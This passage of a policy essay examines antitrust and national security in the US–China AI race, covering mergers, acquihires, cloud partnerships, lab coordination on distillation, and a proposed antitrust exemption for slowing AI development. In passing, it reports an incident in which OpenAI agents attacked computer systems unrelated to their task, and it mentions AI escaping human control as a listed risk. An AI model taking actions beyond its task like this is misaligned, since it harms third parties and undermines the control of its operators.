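Beijing's leverage does matter for mergers, though, because large international deals often need approval from Chinese regulators as well as American ones. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, warned that China has obstructed chip mergers and has made American firms work with Chinese companies as a condition of approval. A chip company may therefore need Beijing's permission to grow by merger, but it does not need permission from Beijing to build new capacity at home.

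The argument about suppliers is stronger, because the Pentagon has already faced a similar problem. Sitaraman cites government auditors who reported in 2019 that 67 percent of 183 major weapons contracts had involved no competition. In cloud computing, four companies submitted final bids for JEDI, a multi-billion-dollar Pentagon contract, and the department judged two of the bids insufficient. A buyer with two choices has little power over price. Relying on one product also lets a single flaw do damage everywhere at once, as in July 2024, when a failure at the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers in airports, hospitals and government agencies.

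Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security, applied this reasoning to Qualcomm, which makes chips for mobile phones. The FTC had sued the company over its patent licensing, and in 2019 the Justice Department took Qualcomm's side, arguing that a remedy would cede leadership in 5G standards to China. Chertoff defended the FTC's case, writing that "a single-source national champion creates an unacceptable risk to American security". Qualcomm won on appeal on grounds unrelated to security, so the court never had to choose between the two views.

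Laskai and Foster acknowledge that size has security benefits too. After Russian hackers got into thousands of networks through software made by SolarWinds, Microsoft slowed the attack by pushing an update to Windows machines everywhere, which a smaller company could not have done. American platforms with users around the world are also a source of intelligence, because US law can compel them to hand over data.

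They still conclude that concentration is worse in the long run, and they suggest ways to get scale without monopoly. The government can use its own spending to create a second supplier. United Launch Alliance had a monopoly on large government rocket launches until NASA and the Pentagon gave SpaceX contracts and technical help. Companies can also do research jointly. A 1984 law relaxed antitrust rules for such projects, which made it possible for fourteen chipmakers to pool some of their research in a consortium called SEMATECH later that decade.

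In July 2025 the Pentagon gave AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Having four suppliers is much better than depending on one, but they are less independent than they look if several of them rent computing power from the same cloud companies.

### Political power and the language of the race

Neo-Brandeisians also worry about what large companies can get from Washington. Seven of the biggest technology firms spent more than $65 million on lobbying in 2020, according to Laskai and Foster. Sitaraman borrows an answer from James Madison, who thought that many competing interests would keep any one of them from capturing the government. Sitaraman expects that if there were more firms with more varied businesses, their lobbying would cancel out more often.

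Competition sometimes reduces lobbying, but competitors can also lobby together for shared interests. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million. More competitors would not necessarily have meant less lobbying on AI regulation.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in its 2023 report *Confronting Tech Power* that companies invoke the race with China to resist regulation, including antitrust. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes the same tactic in debates about AI safety rules. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country can become more secure by giving up oversight in exchange for speed. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly,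 sees control of AI by a few firms as a danger to democracy in its own right.

That bargain only makes sense if the resulting lead lasts, and Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He is writing about safety regulation, but his point also applies to mergers. If a technical lead lasts only months, approving a merger to extend it achieves very little, and the merged firm will last for decades. Someone who expects a sudden, decisive breakthrough in AI could reply that a few months might be enough.

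People in both parties distrust the national-champions argument. Lina Khan wrote in the *New York Times* in February 2025 that the way to stay ahead of China was to promote competition at home. Two months later Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division under President Trump, used a speech at Notre Dame on the conservative roots of antitrust to warn against private as well as government tyranny.

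In *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Ellis and Frederick (2022) complain that Google refused to continue a Pentagon AI contract, Project Maven, in 2018 while doing AI research in China. They would rather rely on newer defence companies such as Anduril and Shield AI. They also answer the former officials who opposed the 2022 antitrust bills, noting that the main Senate bill expressly denied its protections to companies controlled by the Chinese government or another foreign adversary. This much weakens the officials' complaint about equal access. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in a letter supporting the bills that platforms could still add security measures if they applied them fairly to their own products as well.

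Andreessen Horowitz fits neither camp neatly. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk from AI was that China would win, but he also opposed letting big AI companies form a cartel under government protection. In 2024 the firm published *The Little Tech Agenda*, which supports start-ups against incumbents. Yet it also objected to regulators blocking big companies from buying start-ups, for much the same reason as R Street, so "Little Tech" and Big Tech can agree on merger review.

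Some evidence suggests that acquisitions by large tech firms discourage investment in start-ups. Laskai and Foster cite University of Chicago researchers who studied start-ups that Google or Facebook bought between 2006 and 2016. In the three years after a purchase, venture investment in the same field fell by 46 percent and the number of deals by 42 percent. Investors may welcome the chance to sell a start-up to a large tech firm but still avoid funding one that would have to compete with such a firm.

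### China's crackdown and DeepSeek

China acted against its own technology giants for a time, though one might expect it to have protected them if that were the way to win. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for pressing merchants not to sell on rival platforms, and that October they fined the delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan. Alibaba's New York shares lost about four-fifths of their value between October 2020 and October 2022. Officials then softened their tone, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with technology executives, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma.

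Opponents of easing can point out that Alibaba still became one of China's leading AI developers. Supporters can answer that Beijing changed course because the campaign had frightened investors. But the campaign is a poor test of American antitrust, because it mixed competition law with financial regulation, data security and party control, and the companies had little hope of beating the state in court. Abiri also cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang's argument that officials used the campaign to push platforms towards AI and other core technologies, which would make it partly industrial policy.

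Chinese AI developers also compete fiercely with each other. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu face younger companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. After DeepSeek cut its prices in May 2024, Alibaba cut one model's price by 97 percent and Baidu made two of its models free. American firms therefore face numerous Chinese rivals, many with state support, rather than one protected champion. This is fairly close to what Aghion recommends. He, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Legros argue, partly from Chinese evidence, that governments can support an industry without picking champions, as PYMNTS's *Economics Nobel Laureate Backs ‘Competition-Friendly’ Subsidies* reports.

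Both sides cite DeepSeek as evidence. In January 2025 the company, which grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, released a model that came close to the best American ones, and it had reported very low training costs. Khan took this as a warning about what happens when the largest American firms face too little competition. Corrigan thinks American developers had all followed the same expensive approach and that a more varied industry might have produced a similar model in the United States. Supporters of easing antitrust scrutiny think the model shows that the American lead is too small to risk.

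Corrigan's own account makes his conclusion less certain. He says US export controls forced DeepSeek to find a more efficient method, which suggests a shortage of chips mattered at least as much as competition. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, in which case an American lab had paid for part of the work. Even so, a fairly small company got close to the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only very large companies can.

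The strongest reply is that the American lead rests on chips and capital, which clever newcomers can't easily replace. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), estimated that a leading Huawei site has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee. The estimate covers only these two sites, so it doesn't measure the overall gap between the two countries.

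Colossus 2, however, belongs to SpaceX, not to one of the Big Tech AI firms, and xAI, which started building it, was founded only in 2023. Newcomers can evidently raise money on this scale, although they still have to buy the chips from Nvidia. A court order that interrupted Nvidia's supply of chips would be far more dangerous than one about search or app stores, but an order that stopped Nvidia from punishing customers who buy from a rival would not affect its production.

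## Court remedies, deals and cooperation between AI labs

### Google search

Google used the China argument to resist a possible break-up in the search case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally kept its search monopoly, largely by paying Apple and others to make Google their default search engine. That November President Biden's Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

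Google took its national-security concerns to the new administration early in 2025. Shortly before the remedies hearing that April, its head of regulatory affairs, Lee-Anne Mulholland, wrote that the Justice Department's proposals would hold back American innovation during a race with China.

In March the department had already dropped its demand that Google sell its AI stakes and asked only for advance notice of new investments, though it still wanted Google to sell Chrome. Anthropic had told the court that a forced sale of the stakes would make it harder to raise money and would help its larger rivals, and the department accepted that the sale might have unintended consequences for AI. Anthropic's argument was about protecting a challenger and did not depend on competition with China.

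In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome. He found that Google had not used its ownership of the browser to impose the illegal restraints, and that a sale would be messy and risky. Google may keep paying for default placement, but it can't demand exclusivity for its search engine or its Gemini assistant, and it must share some search data with qualified competitors. AI influenced his decision mainly as a source of competition, because investors were pouring money into chatbots that might challenge Google more than any search engine had in years.

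The definition of a qualified competitor excludes any company that poses a risk to national security. This exclusion resembles the one in the 2022 Senate bill, and it addresses the danger of Chinese access to the data while keeping the remedy against Google in place.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department cross-appealed in February. The administration is therefore still seeking stronger remedies than Judge Mehta ordered, even though it wants to beat China in AI.

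### HPE and Juniper

National security seems to have had more influence on a merger between two makers of networking equipment. In January 2025, ten days after President Trump returned to office, the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. Both companies sell wireless networks to large organizations such as hospitals and universities. The department said the merged company and Cisco would together hold more than 70 percent of the American market.

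The department settled that June, shortly before the trial. HPE could buy Juniper if it sold its Instant On business and licensed some software, terms the department called a "novel approach", according to the law firm Proskauer. Officials later defended the settlement on security grounds, saying a stronger American company would help counter Huawei.

That defence doesn't fit the market in the lawsuit very well. American restrictions already kept Huawei out of most US networks, so it was unlikely to win over the hospitals and universities the department was worried about. The merged company might compete better with Huawei abroad, but American buyers would lose a supplier at home. The usual legal test is whether a merger's benefits reach those buyers. Neither of the settlement's main terms concerned Huawei.

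Officials also disagreed about what the intelligence agencies had said. Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division, reportedly opposed the settlement. According to a *Guardian* report cited by Proskauer, CIA director John Ratcliffe contradicted her account of how her division had consulted the agencies. The department fired two of her deputies in July 2025. One of them, Roger Alford, later said publicly that well-connected lobbyists had got the deal through, a claim the department rejected. Several state attorneys general asked to intervene under the Tunney Act, which has a judge review whether a settlement serves the public interest. Unlike market shares, what an intelligence chief told another official in private is hard for a judge to check.

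Slater left on 12 February 2026, after the White House reportedly asked her to resign. Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) describes a series of disputes she lost to senior officials who wanted lighter enforcement, the latest over settlement talks with the ticketing company Live Nation. Proskauer says the property brokers Compass and Anywhere reportedly avoided an in-depth investigation of their merger by appealing to senior officials over her division's objections.

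Ticket sales and estate agency have nothing to do with the race with China. If senior officials overruled Slater in those cases too, access to those officials probably explains more of the leniency than security does. Her acting successor, Omeed Assefi, had backed the original suit against HPE and kept the stricter merger guidelines in force. Proskauer therefore reads Slater's removal as a change in who controls the decisions rather than an immediate change in enforcement policy.

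### AI partnerships and acquihires

The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act makes companies notify the government before a merger worth more than about $130 million and then wait, usually for 30 days. Whether a deal must be reported depends mostly on its form. Buying voting shares triggers the requirement, but buying non-voting shares, or debt that converts into shares later, generally doesn't. Big Tech firms can therefore put billions into an AI lab without filing.

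In an acquihire, the buyer hires a start-up's key staff and pays for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The start-up still exists legally, but often with few of the people who made it valuable. Section 7 of the Clayton Act can still apply to such deals. But enforcers may learn of a deal from the news, after the engineers have already left, and to undo it they would have to send those engineers back.

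The FTC's January 2025 staff report examined three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Together the investors had committed more than $20 billion, in return for shares or rights to revenue. They also got varying rights to be consulted, to limit the lab's dealings with others and to see sensitive technical and business information. The labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

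Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, which must spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers. The lab gets the computing power it needs, the investor gets a stake and a guaranteed customer, and other cloud companies lose the chance to bid for most of the work. FTC staff warned that such terms could make it costly for labs to switch suppliers and harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled engineers. Staff described these as possible effects and did not find that any of the three deals was illegal.

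So far, the partnerships have funded challengers more than they have absorbed them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, thought in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race, although two of its main investors sell competing models. OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in 2025 and began buying large amounts of computing power elsewhere. A smaller lab with fewer offers might not have been able to do so.

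Acquihires look worse. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and to hire its chief executive and some other staff. OpenAI's attempt to buy the company had just collapsed. Google also makes coding tools, but it had plenty of competitors in that market, and another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left of Windsurf.

Nvidia's deal with Groq that December is more troubling. Groq designs chips for running trained AI models. Nvidia reportedly paid about $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other leaders. Nvidia already dominated AI accelerators, so even a small rival mattered to competition. Other companies can in theory license the same designs, but they would not get the engineers who moved to Nvidia.

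Nvidia may well develop Groq's technology faster than Groq could have alone, which would help the United States against China in the short run. But the deal leaves one fewer independent team working on an alternative to Nvidia. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency would examine whether companies were using acquihires to get around merger review.

### Sharing warnings about distillation

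Leading American labs have shared information about Chinese distillation of their models since April 2026. A company that distils a model usually has to send it a huge number of questions, often through many accounts, and a lab that sees only its own traffic may miss the pattern. Exchanging technical warnings carries little antitrust risk under the rule of reason, but the risk grows if the labs share pricing information or jointly decide which customers to cut off.

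Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, want to remove the remaining doubt with their *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would let companies exchange information and help each other counter listed AI security risks. These risks include theft or distillation by certain foreign adversaries, help with making weapons, and AI that escapes human control. This part of the bill expressly doesn't permit price-fixing or boycotts, so labs could warn each other about a suspicious customer but would be wise to decide separately whether to drop that customer.

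Beyond distillation, the bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI if they first send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need his or her approval. In court, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did served another purpose.

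The bill has some gaps. Its ban on price-fixing and boycotts applies only to the provision on sharing information, though the purpose test should catch most abuses of the other provision. The bill also exempts the notices from public disclosure, so a customer or smaller competitor might never learn exactly what the largest labs had agreed to.

Under this bill, concerns about China could count for or against an agreement. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall, and those risks include a foreign adversary developing AI in a threatening way. If the government thought a slowdown would let China catch up, it could make that argument in court.

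Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before the subject became so contentious.

### The request for a pacing exemption

Cooperation between AI labs became contentious because of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026). He argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work could no longer keep up. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, that labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

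Agreeing on pace is the step for which AI labs need legal help. Constantin (2026) explained in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could hold safety talks. Governments would have to permit the talks but not join them. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic on outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." An American waiver would not resolve the antitrust question in Europe, where the Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

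Opponents quickly argued that the proposal would help China, as in Leavy's (2026) *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had claimed that a coordinated slowdown could gain time without giving up the American lead, and he thought even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. But if Chinese labs are only months behind, a year's delay could erase that lead unless something slows them too.

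Two things might limit China's gains if American labs slowed down. Chinese developers have far less access to advanced chips, and Amodei wants to keep export controls on those chips. Those that train on American models' outputs, a practice called distillation, would also have less to copy. Mowshowitz, a commentator who takes the dangers of AI very seriously, agrees with Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Neither can say precisely how long a delay that lead would allow.

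Ferguson objected for a different reason, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep newcomers out while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. The administration later used similar language, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Anthropic can answer that California's SB 53, an AI safety law it supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This helps answer the complaint about regulation, but not the one about an exemption.

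Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, less than a week after Altman's reply. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, and want triple damages and an injunction. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the theory that the slowdown could harm people who pay for subscriptions.

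Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to after the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers.

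The plaintiffs do need to prove an agreement. Promising to admit outside evaluators doesn't limit how fast a lab trains its next model, and two chief executives can each favour a slower pace without promising each other anything. Lehane's statement is probably more useful to the plaintiffs than Altman's, but how useful it is depends on what the companies were working on during those weeks. The plaintiffs would also have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement.

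Hanley and Rao (2026), of the Open Markets Institute, don't think the labs need an antitrust exemption to talk about safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks. Miller, a lawyer who advises companies, partly agrees, saying in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

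Most of the antitrust experts on a panel assembled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also opposed an exemption. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), their most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would be enough. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that officials shouldn't weigh safety against lost competition, because they lack the expertise and would soon start weighing other political goals too.

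The September lawsuit shows the limit of guidance, since a business review letter doesn't stop customers from suing. A letter may be all the labs need to share test results or warnings, where the law is already fairly favorable, but they would still risk triple damages if they promised to hold back better models.

### Why safety researchers are torn

Many people who work on AI safety want less of the rivalry that antitrust law protects. Suppose two labs share a market worth 100, and each can either finish its safety tests or skip them. If only one skips, it releases first and takes 70. Each lab that skips also adds expected losses of 15 to both, because an accident would hurt the whole industry. One lab's payoffs are then:

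| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab tests** | 50 | 15 |
| **Lab skips** | 55 | 20 |

The lab earns 5 more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and end up with 20 each instead of 50. A binding promise to test would make both better off and protect the public.

A price cartel works in much the same way, since two sellers who would otherwise undercut each other both gain, at their customers' expense, by promising not to. When labs agree to delay a model, outsiders may be unable to tell how much of the benefit comes from fewer accidents and how much from weaker competition.

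*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this race more carefully. In its model, teams that spend more on safety fall behind in capability, and the leading team's choice determines the risk for everyone. Adding teams usually made a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, letting teams know how capable their rivals were also raised the risk, because a team that knows it is in a close contest has more reason to cut corners. On that model, labs could do harm by sharing news of their progress, though sharing security warnings could still help.

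But competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", while accepting that commercial pressure also pushes companies towards the bottom. Mowshowitz likes the effect but points out that Anthropic also speeds up the race by trying to lead it, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate.

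If a cartel let a few executives set the pace of AI development, outsiders could not easily check whether they had chosen it for safety or for profit. A slowdown could also preserve the leading lab's position, which is partly why Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself. Merging the labs would reduce rivalry, but it would also leave fewer independent teams to notice mistakes and give even more power to the people in charge.

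A voluntary agreement to slow down might not hold. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, thinks technology executives are too competitive for one and says Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to take part. If Meta and the Chinese labs kept going at full speed, the labs that slowed down would lose customers without reducing the risk much.

Legislation would avoid some of these problems, because a company that obeys a legal limit doesn't need a promise from its rivals. Amodei's second essay, published in November, outlines a law with mandatory testing, outside evaluators and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. OpenAI still favours an agreement among the labs. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported on 30 November that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

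The White House has taken a more modest approach. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Each company can do that without limiting what it sells. If the talks moved on to the pace of AI development, White House encouragement would not make an agreement legal. In 1940, oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.
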